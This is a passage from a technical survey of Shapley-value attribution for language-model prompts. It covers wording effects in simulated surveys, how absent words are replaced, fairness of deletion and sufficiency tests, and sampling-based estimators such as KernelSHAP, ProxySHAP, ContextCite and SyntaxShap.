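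The new test puts "only" before the $200 price of flight A. In the original wording of task 7, this raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing A from 0.438 to 0.531, which looks like a human framing effect. Mohammadi then repeated the comparison under every combination of the ten edits. Adding "only" had these effects on the probability of the cheaper flight:

| Effect of "only" | Wordings |
|---|---|
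| Lowered it | 429 |
| Left it unchanged | 248 |
| Raised it | 347 |

The average effect on the score was −0.01, and the Shapley value of "only" in this game was 0.03. Replacing "costs" with "is priced at" alone made the effect disappear. A researcher who tried a single wording could have reported a framing effect, no effect or the opposite effect. The counts aren't an estimate for all possible wordings, because the 1,024 versions combine the same ten edits, which Mohammadi chose by hand.

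Other effects were more consistent but went in an unexpected direction. On the same task, "only" made the cheaper flight less likely in 1,021 wordings for Gemma 4 31B and in 994 for Gemma 4 12B. The phrase "as much as" was meant to make the $350 flight look expensive, but it made Muse Glimmer more likely to choose that flight in all 1,024 wordings. The phrase may have suggested something the question doesn't mention, such as better service. Besides sensitivity to wording, then, there is the problem that a stable effect can differ from the one the researcher intended.

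Wording also affected the estimates that a market researcher would report. Mohammadi used regressions on the scores to estimate how much each model would pay to save an hour of travel. For Muse Glimmer, the estimate was $61 in the original wording and ranged from $47 to $86 across the 1,024 versions. The estimates for the other three models stayed between $44 and $65.

### Personas

Simulated surveys often include a persona, a description of the person the model should represent. Mohammadi put a persona in a system message before the flight question and treated its sentences as additional players. These are the results for Gemma 4 12B on task 7.

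| Persona | Probability of A | Attribute share of the question | Persona's share of all credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.915 | 21.2% | |
| A consumer | 0.562 | 33.5% | 1.0% |
| A budget-conscious consumer | almost 1 | 45.8% | 12.6% |
| The same, with age, job and travel habits | almost 1 | 42.5% | 8.1% |

The sentence "You are a consumer" contains no information about taste or income, yet it turned a strong preference into a near tie. It received only 1% of the credit, partly because a persona can change how the model responds to the other words, and Shapley's rule then gives those words some of the credit for the change.

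The reference may also matter, because underscores replace an absent persona but the system message remains in every coalition. If simply having a system message changes the answer, no player's Shapley value will include that effect. The drop from 0.915 to 0.562 includes any such effect, while the persona's 1% does not.

Across the 16 tasks, no description had a median share of more than 8% of the credit in any model. A description could still have a large practical effect. For example, the budget-conscious persona reduced Gemma 4 31B's estimated willingness to pay from $51 to $25 an hour.

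Suchecki and Florès instead look at differences between respondents. They described 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey to two models and compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with the participants' own. The descriptions accounted for only 19% of the variation in the participants' answers, but 62% of the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and 47% in GPT-5-mini's. The personas therefore determined the simulated answers far more than the same facts determine real people's answers.

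Suchecki and Florès also use Shapley values, but to divide explained variance among attributes such as country and personal values, rather than one answer among the words of a prompt. A persona can therefore get little credit in each prompt and still account for most of the differences among simulated respondents. When they withheld the most influential attribute, the second-ranked one took its place in 13 of the 15 questions, much as a second copy of a fact does when the first is deleted.

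### Real scenarios instead of blanks

Underscores create prompts that no survey would contain. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (Anesti, Hill and Joseph, 2025) avoids underscores by switching each player between two real values, as the edit game does with the price. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo descriptions of people from the Bank of England's survey on inflation. The prompt also stated recent price rises, and the model chose the range that best described how prices had changed over the past year. The value of the coalition is the midpoint of that range.

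The three players are food and restaurant prices, energy prices and all other prices. When a player is present, the prompt gives its actual inflation rate before February 2023, such as 88% for energy. When it is absent, the prompt gives a normal rate, which can be the long-run average or zero.

The study uses zero as the reference in its main calculation and a temperature of zero for the answers. The table compares the Shapley values with the effects of changing one component at a time, in percentage points of perceived inflation. The last column multiplies each component's inflation by its weight in the official price index.

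| Component | One at a time | Shapley value | Inflation times weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and restaurants | 7.04 | 6.18 | 2.4 |
| Energy | 1.74 | 2.79 | 3.6 |
| Everything else | 2.10 | 1.76 | 3.9 |

GPT-3.5 gave far too much weight to food, as people also tend to do. Energy's Shapley value is 60% higher than its one-at-a-time effect, which Anesti and colleagues attribute to an interaction between high food and energy prices. But some of the difference could arise because the one-at-a-time effects seem to hold the other components at their long-run averages, while the Shapley values set them to zero.

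The paper gives 11.73 as the sum of the Shapley values, but the three printed figures add up to 10.73, so one of those figures may be a misprint. The model's average answer was 11.80, which is 0.07 higher than the stated sum. Efficiency requires this gap because the reference scored 0.07, but Anesti and colleagues interpret it as a small inconsistency in the model's attitudes.

This design answers an economist's question more directly than a game with individual words as players would. Every coalition is a sensible prompt, eight versions per person are enough for an exact calculation, and the credit for energy clearly represents the effect of 88% inflation compared with none. But the surrounding words never change, so they can't receive credit, and the method can't detect the kind of dependence on wording that Mohammadi found. Adding a few rewordings as players would test for it, but each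 one would double the number of prompts.

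## Deleting, padding or masking: what replaces an absent word

A language model's input can't contain an empty position, so an absent word must be either replaced or deleted. Mohammadi replaced absent words with underscores, TokenSHAP deletes them, and one of SHAP's examples replaces them with an ellipsis. This choice affects the value of every coalition except the full prompt, so it affects the credits too.

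### Eight replacements for one word

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example sentence "He is a green hand", in which "green hand" means a beginner. Suppose each word is one token, and an analyst wants to know how much "green" helps the model conclude that the man is a beginner.

| Replacement for "green" | Length and position | Grammar | What the credit compares the word with |
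|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | one token shorter, and "hand" moves forward | intact, with a new meaning: "He is a hand" | leaving the word out |
| Pad token | unchanged | broken by a filler | a filler |
| End-of-text token | unchanged | cut in two | a break between documents |
| Mask token or underscore | unchanged if the mark is one token | a visible gap | a blank |
| Zero embedding | unchanged | no word, only a list of zeros | an input that matches no token |
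| Random token | unchanged | usually broken: "He is a Tuesday hand" | arbitrary text |
| Blocked attention | unchanged | a gap that no other token can read | a word the model can't see |
| Plausible substitutes | unchanged if each is one token | intact: "He is a farm hand" | what the context would lead one to expect |

Deletion suits someone who plans to shorten the prompt, because it produces the text they would actually use.

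Software adds pad tokens to make the texts in a batch equally long, and it normally has the model ignore them. If the analyst keeps that setting, padding amounts to blocking attention. Otherwise the model reads a token that it may never have learned to use. An end-of-text token separates documents in the training data, so it may lead the model to treat "He is a" as unrelated to what follows. (DeltaTrace, a method for attributing reasoning traces, masks text with this token.)

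A zero embedding removes the word's content, but the other tokens still give some attention to its position. Blocking attention to that position prevents this, and the remaining tokens share the attention it would have received. The block has to start in the first layer, because otherwise "hand" will already contain information from the removed word "green".

Applying one rule to a whole prompt is hard. Mohammadi removed absent line breaks and commas instead of replacing them with underscores, because an underscore right after "$200" would fuse with the price. The prompts in that game therefore differ somewhat in length. In a version that replaced absent words with empty strings, Qwen's chat template also trimmed spaces at the edges of the message when the outer words were missing.

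### Fixed replacements and averages

Let $f$ be the score of a prompt, $x_S$ the words that are present, and $\bar{S}$ the positions of the absent ones. With a fixed replacement $r$, the value of a coalition is

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, r_{\bar{S}})$$

An absent word can be replaced with ordinary text. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, explain how FinBERT, a classifier for financial text, rates the sentence "The company reported strong earnings for this quarter". Their reference sentence is "The company reported financial statement for this year". On a scale from −1 to 1, the first sentence scores 0.94 and the reference scores −0.04. "Strong" gets a credit of 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and "for this quarter" −0.02, which add up to the difference of 0.98. Mixed versions such as "strong financial statement" are clumsy but resemble real text. However, the analyst has to write the neutral sentence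 by hand, and a different one could give different credits.

Averaging over many replacements avoids relying on a single one. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, describe two kinds of average. The interventional average draws the replacements $x'$ without looking at the words that remain:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar{S}})\big]$$

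The conditional average draws replacements that fit the remaining words:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar{S}}) \,\big|\, x_S\big]$$

Lundberg and Lee used the interventional average as an approximation to the conditional one that takes less computation. Jumelet and Zuidema also summarise a causal argument for it, which is that removing a word is an intervention and so should break the link between that word and the rest. The argument for the conditional average is that it keeps the input realistic.

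One of the artificial languages in their experiments shows how much the choice of replacement matters. A string belongs to the language if its first two symbols are the same. Suppose there are ten equally common symbols, and a perfect model gives 1 to valid strings and 0 to all others. The string to explain starts with "a a", and those two symbols are the players.

| Replacement | Neither present | One present | Both present | Credit of each |
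|---|---|---|---|---|
| "b" in both positions | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "b" in the first, "c" in the second | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Interventional average | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Conditional average over valid strings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The model depends entirely on these two symbols, yet two of the four rules give them no credit. The first puts "b" in both positions, which happens to make the reference valid too. The second is the conditional average, which restores either symbol from the other and fills in a matching pair even when both are absent.

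Mohammadi points out that the conditional average can also credit a word that the model does not use. Suppose a prompt contains "Barack Obama" and the model uses only the surname. The first name makes the surname almost certain, so the conditional average gives each name about half of the credit, while the interventional average gives "Barack" none.

For language models, the difficulty is finding the right distribution of substitutes. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, obtain it from the model itself. Their score for the $i$-th prompt token compares the probability of the stored answer $y$ with its average over every token $w$ that could stand in that position:

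$$A_i = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{w} b_i(w)\, p(y \mid x_{i \to w})}$$

Here $x_{i \to w}$ is the prompt with $w$ in position $i$. By Bayes' rule, the weight $b_i(w)$ is proportional to the probability of $w$ after the words before it, multiplied by the probability of the remaining words once $w$ is in place. If we replace "green" in "He is a green hand", "farm" gets a reasonable weight, but "old", which would change the meaning from beginner to expert, gets very little because "a old" is ungrammatical.

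This is a leave-one-out score, not a Shapley value. It also has a ceiling. The sum in the denominator includes the original token, so it is at least $b_i(x_i)\,p(y \mid x)$, and therefore

$$A_i \le -\log b_i(x_i)$$

If the rest of the prompt makes a word 90% certain, that word's score can't exceed 0.105, even if the answer would be completely different without it. The score measures what the word adds to the information in its context. This helps find surprising words that shaped an answer, but it can give a low score to a word that the model needs if the context makes it predictable.

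Averaging exactly over the possible replacements for an absent word requires the model to consider every token in its vocabulary for each position. Shapley values would need such an average for every coalition, with many words missing at once. Mohammadi calls the required distribution intractable and uses a fixed replacement instead.

### Whether a mask token means absence

Qin and colleagues use a simpler method, replacing absent words with a mask token. They measure interactions, the extra effect that a group of words has only when all of them are present. They write that masking removes a word's meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts", which are effects that arise because the input is unlike anything in the training data. They reject zeros and averages as replacements because these add artificial information, such as black or grey dots in an image.

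In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at Guide Labs describe the company's model Steerling-8B. They argue that zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks are all unfamiliar to the model, so the change in the output shows how the model extrapolates, not what the word did. They consider an attribution valid only if the model's training included the altered inputs that the attribution uses.

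The disagreement matters for Shapley values because they depend on the same masked outputs. If each interaction is split equally among its words, a word's shares add up to its Shapley value.

The 50 open models that Qin and colleagues tested come from families such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen, which are trained to predict the next token. That training doesn't teach them to treat any token as a missing word. Their training data may include fill-in-the-blank exercises with underscores, but those exercises seldom leave out half of the words. Qin and colleagues support their claim about the mask with an argument rather than a measurement. Their proof that the interactions reproduce the model's output on every masked input would hold for any replacement. They also show that their ranking of models barely changes with the threshold for a strong interaction, but they used the same mask throughout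 that check.

Their main finding could partly result from the model's unfamiliarity with masked input. After small changes of format, such as "ANSWERS" for "Answers", between 60% and 80% of the strong interactions changed considerably even when the model's answer didn't. Interactions among many words were the least stable. Calculating an interaction among $k$ words involves adding and subtracting $2^k$ outputs. If erratic reactions to masks gave each output an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the interaction's error would have standard deviation $2^{k/2}\sigma$, which is $2\sigma$ for two words and $8\sigma$ for six. Real instability in the model could produce the same pattern. Repeating the measurements with a different replacement for absent words would help distinguish the two explanations.

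Steerling-8B is in a better position, because its training hides each token with a probability $t$ between 0 and 1 and asks the model to restore the hidden ones. If training draws $t$ uniformly, the chance that exactly $k$ of $n$ tokens are hidden is

$$\int_0^1 \binom{n}{k} t^k (1-t)^{n-k}\, dt = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

Every number of hidden tokens is then equally likely. Shapley's rule also gives equal weight to every coalition size, and to every coalition of a given size, so the model would be trained on masked inputs in the proportions that Shapley values require. However, Steerling-8B writes in blocks, each of which can use earlier blocks as context, so the match extends to the prompt only if training also hid tokens in those earlier blocks. Madsen and colleagues define input attribution by removing one token at a time, not by Shapley's rule.

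But a trained mask means that there is a word for the model to guess, not that the word is absent. Ideally, the model's prediction is a conditional average over all the words that could fill the gap, weighted by how well they fit, with the consequences described above. If the visible words imply the hidden one, its meaning is still largely available to the model. So even a mask the model was trained on doesn't do what Qin and colleagues say it does.

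Older evidence gives limited support for the value of training on masks. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) compared inputs made entirely of mask tokens with inputs made entirely of pad tokens in BERT-type models, which are also trained to restore masked words. A neutral reference should give an output near zero.

| Input made only of | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
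|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Pad tokens | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

The mask was much more neutral for long inputs but hardly better for a single token. BERT's original training replaced only about 12% of tokens with masks, so a text made only of masks was also unlike its training data. A neutral output for an empty input also doesn't show that the model correctly processes a single mask in a sentence. For models without a mask token, such as GPT, Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest a zero embedding or a pad token, two of the replacements that Madsen and colleagues object to.

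On balance, the objection to untrained masks is the stronger position. Instead of training the model on masks, an analyst can avoid most unfamiliar input by replacing one real wording with another, as Chen and Guo do with their neutral sentence and Mohammadi does in the edit game. The resulting credits apply to that replacement, not to the absence of a word.

### How much the audit depends on underscores

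The choice of replacement wouldn't matter if every replacement simply removed the word. Mohammadi tested whether it matters on Qwen 3.8 27B by repeating the word game for all 16 flight tasks with empty strings and with five sets of random tokens instead of underscores. Two other versions kept the underscores but changed the scale of the score. The last two columns compare each word's credit with its credit in the original game.

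| Version | Median attribute share | Words with the same sign | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underscores, log-odds | 19.1% | | |
| Empty strings | 24.6% | 71% | 0.67 |
| Random tokens, five sets | 19.4–23.3% | 71–75% | 0.58–0.65 |
| Probability of A | 16.4% | 89% | 0.94 |
| Log-probability of A | 24.2% | 87% | 0.94 |

The prices and travel times get a minority of Qwen's credit in every version, so Mohammadi's conclusion doesn't depend on the underscore or on log-odds. Their share still varies considerably, from 16.4%, where the average price or time gets 2.2 times the credit of the average other player, to 24.6%, where it gets 3.7 times as much.

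The credits of single words are much less stable. When the replacement changed, between 25% and 30% of them switched sign, so a word that had favoured flight A now favoured flight B, or the reverse. The ranking of the words also changed considerably. A share can stay the same despite these changes because it adds up the sizes of four credits and ignores their signs. Changing the scale of the score affected the ranking much less, with a correlation of 0.94.

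Some of the disagreement may be noise. The versions with a different scale reuse the same model outputs, while each new replacement needs new prompts, which add new sampling error. Qwen's scores also have a measurement floor of 0.31 log-odds, compared with less than a millionth for the other three models. Credits close to zero can easily change sign for these reasons. Repeating the underscore game with a fresh sample of joining orders would show how much two runs differ when the replacement is the same.

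The check covers one model and one product. It did not include Muse Glimmer, which had the lowest attribute share, so the finding that "B." was the most influential word in that model's prompt is still based only on replacing absent words with underscores. A claim about a particular word needs its own check with at least one other replacement.

### Deletion and insertion tests

Researchers often test faithfulness by removing words, which also requires choosing what replaces them. A deletion test removes the highest-ranked words first and records how far the score falls, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues did for MExGen. An insertion test starts from an empty prompt, adds the highest-ranked words first and records how far the score rises. Two related measures remove words in a single step. Comprehensiveness is the drop in score when the top words are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when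 only the top words remain. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

These tests favour a method that uses the same replacement as they do. Suppose a two-word prompt scores 10 in full, and removing one word gives the following scores.

| Replacement | Score without A | Score without B |
|---|---|---|
| Underscore | 4 | 6 |
| Deletion | 7 | 5 |

If replacing word A with an underscore lowers the score by 6 and replacing word B lowers it by 4, a leave-one-out method that uses underscores ranks A first. If deleting A lowers the score by 3 and deleting B lowers it by 5, a method that deletes words ranks B first. Each ranking is correct for its own replacement, so a test that removes the top-ranked word and measures the fall in score favors the method that uses the same replacement as the test.

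If a deletion test replaces words the same way a leave-one-out method does, no other method can score better on the test's first step, because that step repeats the measurement leave-one-out used to rank the words. AgentSHAP's test was partly circular for the same reason. Shapley values also benefit when the test replaces absent words the same way they do, but less so, because they average over many coalitions.

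Sinha Roy and Kundu may have benefited from this effect. Their method, a variant of Integrated Gradients and not a Shapley method, uses mask tokens as its reference, while the older method they compare it with uses pad tokens. Their tests mask the top 20% of words. On SST2, a dataset of film reviews, the new method's comprehensiveness for DistilBERT was 0.389, compared with 0.301 for the older one. For BERT, both scored 0.293. The new method also follows a different path from the reference to the prompt, so we can't tell from these numbers which change helped. Running both methods with both references, and testing each under both replacements, would separate the effect of the reference from that of the path.

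### Keeping the same amount of text

A test can also be unfair because it keeps more text for one method than for another. This happens in soft tests, which use the credits as probabilities. If a word's credit is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the sufficiency test keeps the word 80% of the time and otherwise sets its embedding to zero. It then measures how close the model's next-token probabilities stay to those for the full prompt. Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that when a method gives generally high credits, the test keeps more words, and the method can score well for that reason alone.

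Their results for a Llama model on IMDb film reviews show how serious this problem is. None of the methods is a Shapley method. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Average number of words kept | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM (Huang and Chan's own) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random credits | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
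| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random credits came second because they kept the most text. Huang and Chan's solution is to raise all of a method's credits $s_1, \dots, s_m$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, credits of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 keep half of the words on average. Squaring them preserves their order but lowers them to 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which keep about 36%. Every method then keeps the same expected share of the text. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and calculate the area under the resulting curve.

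With this correction, random credits had the lowest average sufficiency on both models in the main experiment, Llama and Mistral. The corrected comprehensiveness test was worse at separating good methods from random credits. Random credits beat three of the eight real methods on one model, and on the other they beat two and tied with a third. Huang and Chan note that most methods beat random credits only at targets above 50%. They can't tell whether the model needs that much context or the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

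Anyone who applies the test to Shapley values has to convert them first, because they can be negative or greater than 1. The test depends on the size of the values as well as their order, so the conversion could change the result.

Even with equal amounts of text, the input is unlike the model's training data because the test still sets embeddings to zero, which Huang and Chan list among its limitations. They also run a version that holds the attention weights at their values for the original prompt. Attention then can't shift when words are removed, so the result mainly reflects the loss of the words' content. This makes the test more specific but moves the model even further from how it normally works.

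Jumelet and Zuidema used models whose rules they already knew, so their test did not require choosing a replacement. They trained small networks to tell valid strings in an artificial language from slightly corrupted ones, until the networks made no mistakes. In the language described earlier, a faithful method should find a strong interaction between the first two symbols. The score depends only on how highly the method ranks that pair, so they could compare different replacements without favouring any of them. They tested methods that measure interactions between pairs, some based on Shapley's rule, rather than methods that assign credit to single words.

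Some combinations of method and replacement recovered the rules, but performance varied widely. Jumelet and Zuidema then tested a language model that judges whether English sentences are acceptable, and found that success on the artificial languages might not predict success there. Even if a replacement works on a small model with known rules, analysts therefore still need to test it on the model they want to explain.

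## Sampling and cheaper games: the cost in model calls

The model has to process the altered prompt for every coalition, whatever replaces the absent words. An exact calculation with 50 players requires all $2^{50}$ coalitions. An analyst can instead estimate the values from a sample of coalitions, or switch to a different game that is easier to solve exactly.

### A budget for 50 sentences

Permutation sampling draws $m$ random joining orders and averages each player's marginal contributions over them. Every order starts at the empty prompt and ends at the full one, so those two need only one call each. Each order has $n-1$ other coalitions, so the total is at most $m(n-1)+2$ calls. Caching those coalitions too saves little, because two random orders of 50 players seldom share a coalition except near the ends.

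If a player's marginal contributions have a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$ across orders, its credit estimated from $m$ sampled orders has a standard error of $\sigma_i/\sqrt{m}$. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many orders.

Suppose a prompt has 50 sentences of 20 tokens each, the model's answer has 500 tokens, and the full prompt is worth 1 more than the empty one. The average credit per sentence is then 0.02. Suppose also that one sentence adds 1 in 2% of the orders and nothing in the rest, so its credit is also 0.02 and its $\sigma_i$ is 0.14. The times in the table assume that scoring a stored answer takes 0.1 seconds, writing a new one takes 10 seconds, and the calls run one after another.

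| Orders | Model calls | Standard error | Fixed-answer scoring | Regeneration | Tokens written in regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,902 | 0.014 | 8 minutes | 14 hours | 2.5 million |
| 400 | 19,602 | 0.007 | 33 minutes | 54 hours | 9.8 million |
| 1,600 | 78,402 | 0.0035 | 2.2 hours | 9 days | 39 million |

Both approaches need the same number of calls, but regeneration has to produce the 500 answer tokens one at a time. Running calls in parallel makes both faster but doesn't reduce the number of tokens a user pays for.

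After 100 orders, the standard error is still 70% of the credit, so the ranking of ordinary sentences would be mostly noise, and random decoding would add more.

### Getting more out of each call

A simple improvement is to follow every random order with its reverse. A player that joins early in one order joins late in the other, so the pair covers both situations. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) include this version of permutation sampling among the baselines in *MaxShapley*.

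In the earlier game with a question, a passage and an instruction, the question's Shapley value is 5, but adding the players in a single order gives it 0, 6 or 12. Averaging an order with its reverse gives 6 for two of the three possible pairs and 3 for the third. An estimate from two independent orders has a standard deviation of 3.8, compared with 1.4 for an order and its reverse, which take the same number of calls. If a game has no joint effects among three or more players, one such pair gives the exact Shapley values, because each player comes after a given partner in exactly one of the two orders and so receives half of their joint effect.

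KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP, uses regression instead of joining orders. It fits a formula with one number per player to the values of the coalitions:

$$\min_{\beta} \sum_{S} \mu(S) \Big( \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i - v(S) \Big)^2, \qquad \mu(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The weight $\mu(S)$ is infinite for the empty and full coalitions. *Improving KernelSHAP* explains that this forces $\beta_0$ to equal $v(\emptyset)$ and the other coefficients to add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. With these weights, the best-fitting coefficients are the Shapley values. In the three-part game, the six remaining coalitions each have a weight of 1/3, and the best fit gives the Shapley values 5, 5 and 2.

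In practice the analyst fits the formula to a sample of coalitions. Drawing them in proportion to their weights favours nearly empty and nearly full prompts. With 50 players, about 23% of the draws have only one player present or only one absent.

*Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) notes that every coalition sampled for KernelSHAP's regression helps to estimate all the players' credits, whereas a coalition in permutation sampling helps to estimate only those of the player who has just joined and the player who joins next. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared the two approaches on two decision trees, one with ten features and one that used only three of 100. Regression gave much more accurate Shapley values for the same number of evaluations, though it included a penalty that favours simple solutions.

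One advantage of permutation sampling is that its error is easy to calculate. In 2019, *The Explanation Game* noted that nobody had proved that a regression on sampled coalitions estimates Shapley values, so its confidence intervals depended on assuming that it does. Researchers have since shown that the estimates approach the true values as the sample grows, and that any bias is small in practice even for modest samples. KernelSHAP also benefits from pairing each sampled coalition with its complement, the prompt that contains only the missing players. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for Shapley values, recommends this.

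### Fitting trees and solving them exactly

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses decision trees, which, unlike a linear formula, can represent the fact that a question is useless without its passage. Its method, ProxySHAP, has four steps.

1. Sample some coalitions and calculate their values with the real model.
2. Train a set of decision trees to predict a coalition's value from the list of players present.
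3. Calculate the exact Shapley values of the trees.
4. Estimate the Shapley values of the trees' errors from the same sample, and add them.

Step 3 takes little time because each end point, or leaf, of a tree is a very simple game. Suppose a leaf has the value $c$ and a coalition reaches it only if $r$ particular players are present and $\ell$ others are absent. The leaf's contributions to the players' credits are then

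$$\frac{(r-1)!\,\ell!}{(r+\ell)!}\,c \;\text{ for each required player,} \qquad -\frac{r!\,(\ell-1)!}{(r+\ell)!}\,c \;\text{ for each excluded player,}$$

and zero for everyone else. The three-part game fits into a tree with two leaves that matter.

| Leaf | Value | Question | Passage | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and passage present, instruction absent | 6 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| All three present | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
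| Sum | | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Step 4 keeps the original game as the target. Without it, the result would be the trees' exact Shapley values, and the trees may not match the language model. The correction is possible because Shapley values are additive and the original game is the sum of the trees' predictions and their errors. Thies and colleagues prove that the variance of this kind of correction is at most proportional to $\log n$ divided by the number of sampled coalitions. The proof assumes a fresh sample, but reusing the trees' training sample worked better in their experiments.

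Most of those experiments estimated interactions between two or three players rather than credits for single players. They covered 54 datasets and many budgets, and measured squared error relative to the size of the true interactions. ProxySHAP usually had the lowest error, often by orders of magnitude. An extension of KernelSHAP could beat it on pairs of players in datasets with about 30 features when the budget was large. For pairs in medium-sized games, the correction in step 4 helped only with more than about 10,000 coalitions. It helped more reliably for single-player credits.

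These results may not carry over to generated text. Only one of the 54 datasets contains purely language tasks, and its model classifies film reviews with 14 players. An exact calculation for 14 players takes 16,384 calls, which is practical for a small classifier. Many of the tabular datasets used tree-based models, which trees can imitate easily, although ProxySHAP also did well on other kinds of model. When each call regenerates an answer, the number of calls still largely determines the running time. Under the budget assumptions above, even 2,000 coalitions would take more than five hours.

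Another kind of proxy is a smaller language model that scores the coalitions in place of the original. Liu and colleagues found that the smaller the proxy, the less its leave-one-out effects matched the original's.

### ContextCite: a sparse line with a different target

*ContextCite* (2024) presents a method that looks like KernelSHAP but doesn't estimate Shapley values. Its players, which the paper calls sources, are usually the sentences of a context.

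1. Create random versions of the context, keeping each source with probability $p$.
2. Score the stored answer under each version in a single pass, using the log odds of its probability. (For a long answer, whose probability is tiny, this is almost the same as the log-probability.)
3. Fit a linear formula with one weight per source, using Lasso, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero.
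4. Use the weights as credits.

The Lasso penalty keeps the number of model calls low. Without a penalty, KernelSHAP needs at least about as many coalitions as players to determine the credits. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which adapts the procedure to tokens, explains that Lasso can work with fewer coalitions than there are sources, because a generated passage often depends on only a few sources.

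If $p$ is one half, every coalition is equally likely, and a fit without the penalty would give the Banzhaf values. In the three-part game these are 4.5, 4.5 and 1.5. This fit predicts −3 for the empty prompt and 7.5 for the full one, while the true values are 0 and 12. Covert and colleagues note that a weighted linear fit satisfies efficiency only if the empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, and ContextCite gives them finite weight.

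With a complete set of coalitions, the penalty then reduces each weight by the same amount. A penalty that subtracts 2 would leave weights of 2.5, 2.5 and 0, so the instruction would seem irrelevant even though removing it from the full prompt halves the score. Liu and colleagues describe ContextCite's weights as approximate leave-one-out effects. That description fits if $p$ is close to 1 or the sources have no joint effects, but otherwise the weights can differ a lot from the leave-one-out effects.

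ContextCite still measures the language model's behaviour, since every score comes from running the model on an altered context. Its weights aren't Shapley values, which may not matter to someone who wants to find the two or three sentences behind an answer, but should matter to someone who has to divide a payment.

### SyntaxShap: coalitions that follow the grammar

The estimators described so far choose coalitions at random. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) reduced their number by keeping only connected stretches of neighbouring words. In *SyntaxShap*, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) used grammar instead of distance to choose coalitions.

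The method starts with a dependency tree, which connects each word to the word it modifies. In "He is a green hand", the verb "is" is at the top level, "He" and "hand" are at the second, and "a" and "green" are at the third. An allowed coalition contains every word above some level, any selection of words at that level, and nothing below it. A word's credit is its average marginal contribution to the allowed coalitions that extend no lower than its own level.

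For "green", the method uses six combinations of the other words: the empty text, "is", "He is", "is hand", "He is hand" and "He is a hand". A Shapley value would use all 16 combinations of the other four words. The reduction grows with sentence length. With one word at the top and four more levels of three words each, the method calculates 187 marginal contributions, compared with 53,248 for exact Shapley values. The reduction is smaller when many words are at one level, because the method still goes through every selection within a level.

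Under this rule, the word at the top, usually the main verb, can join only the empty text, so its credit is its effect alone. Any effect it has in combination with its subject or object counts only towards the other words.

In the three-part game, if the question is at the top of a tree and the other two parts are below it, the question gets 0, the passage 6 and the instruction 2. If the passage is at the top instead, the question gets 6 and the passage 0, although the two contribute equally to every coalition. The credits add up to 8 in both cases, not 12. This loss of efficiency comes from the restricted set of coalitions and the way the method averages over them. Amara and colleagues attribute it to the fact that adding a word can lower a language model's score, but ordinary Shapley values satisfy efficiency for any value function, including those that can decrease when a word is added.

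The researchers explained GPT-2's and Mistral 7B's predictions of a single next token for sentences of up to 15 tokens. To test faithfulness, they kept only the top-ranked half of the words and measured how much the probabilities of the model's ten most likely next tokens changed, so lower numbers are better. These are the results on Generics, a dataset of general statements.

| Method | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 |
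|---|---|---|
| Random credits | 0.711 | 0.572 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.760 | 0.257 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.786 | 0.283 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.638 | 0.350 |
| SyntaxShap, favouring the top levels | 0.674 | 0.429 |

SyntaxShap did best on Mistral but worse than both leave-one-out and sampled Shapley values on GPT-2, and the two other datasets show the same pattern. The Mistral results are hard to interpret because leave-one-out and Shapley sampling did worse than random credits there, but far better than random on GPT-2. SyntaxShap's lead on Mistral could therefore come from a problem in how the software removed words from the input or chose its samples, rather than from its use of grammar. Exact Shapley values would have helped to settle this, and they take around 1,000 short passes per sentence on the Generics dataset, where sentences average about ten tokens.

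Amara and colleagues also examined 22 cases in which Mistral seemed to ignore a negation, as in "A father is not a father". SyntaxShap ranked the negation as the most important word in more than 80% of them. The researchers conclude that the model's reasoning differs from human expectations. The ranking may also be wrong, and comparing the predictions with and without "not" would test this directly.

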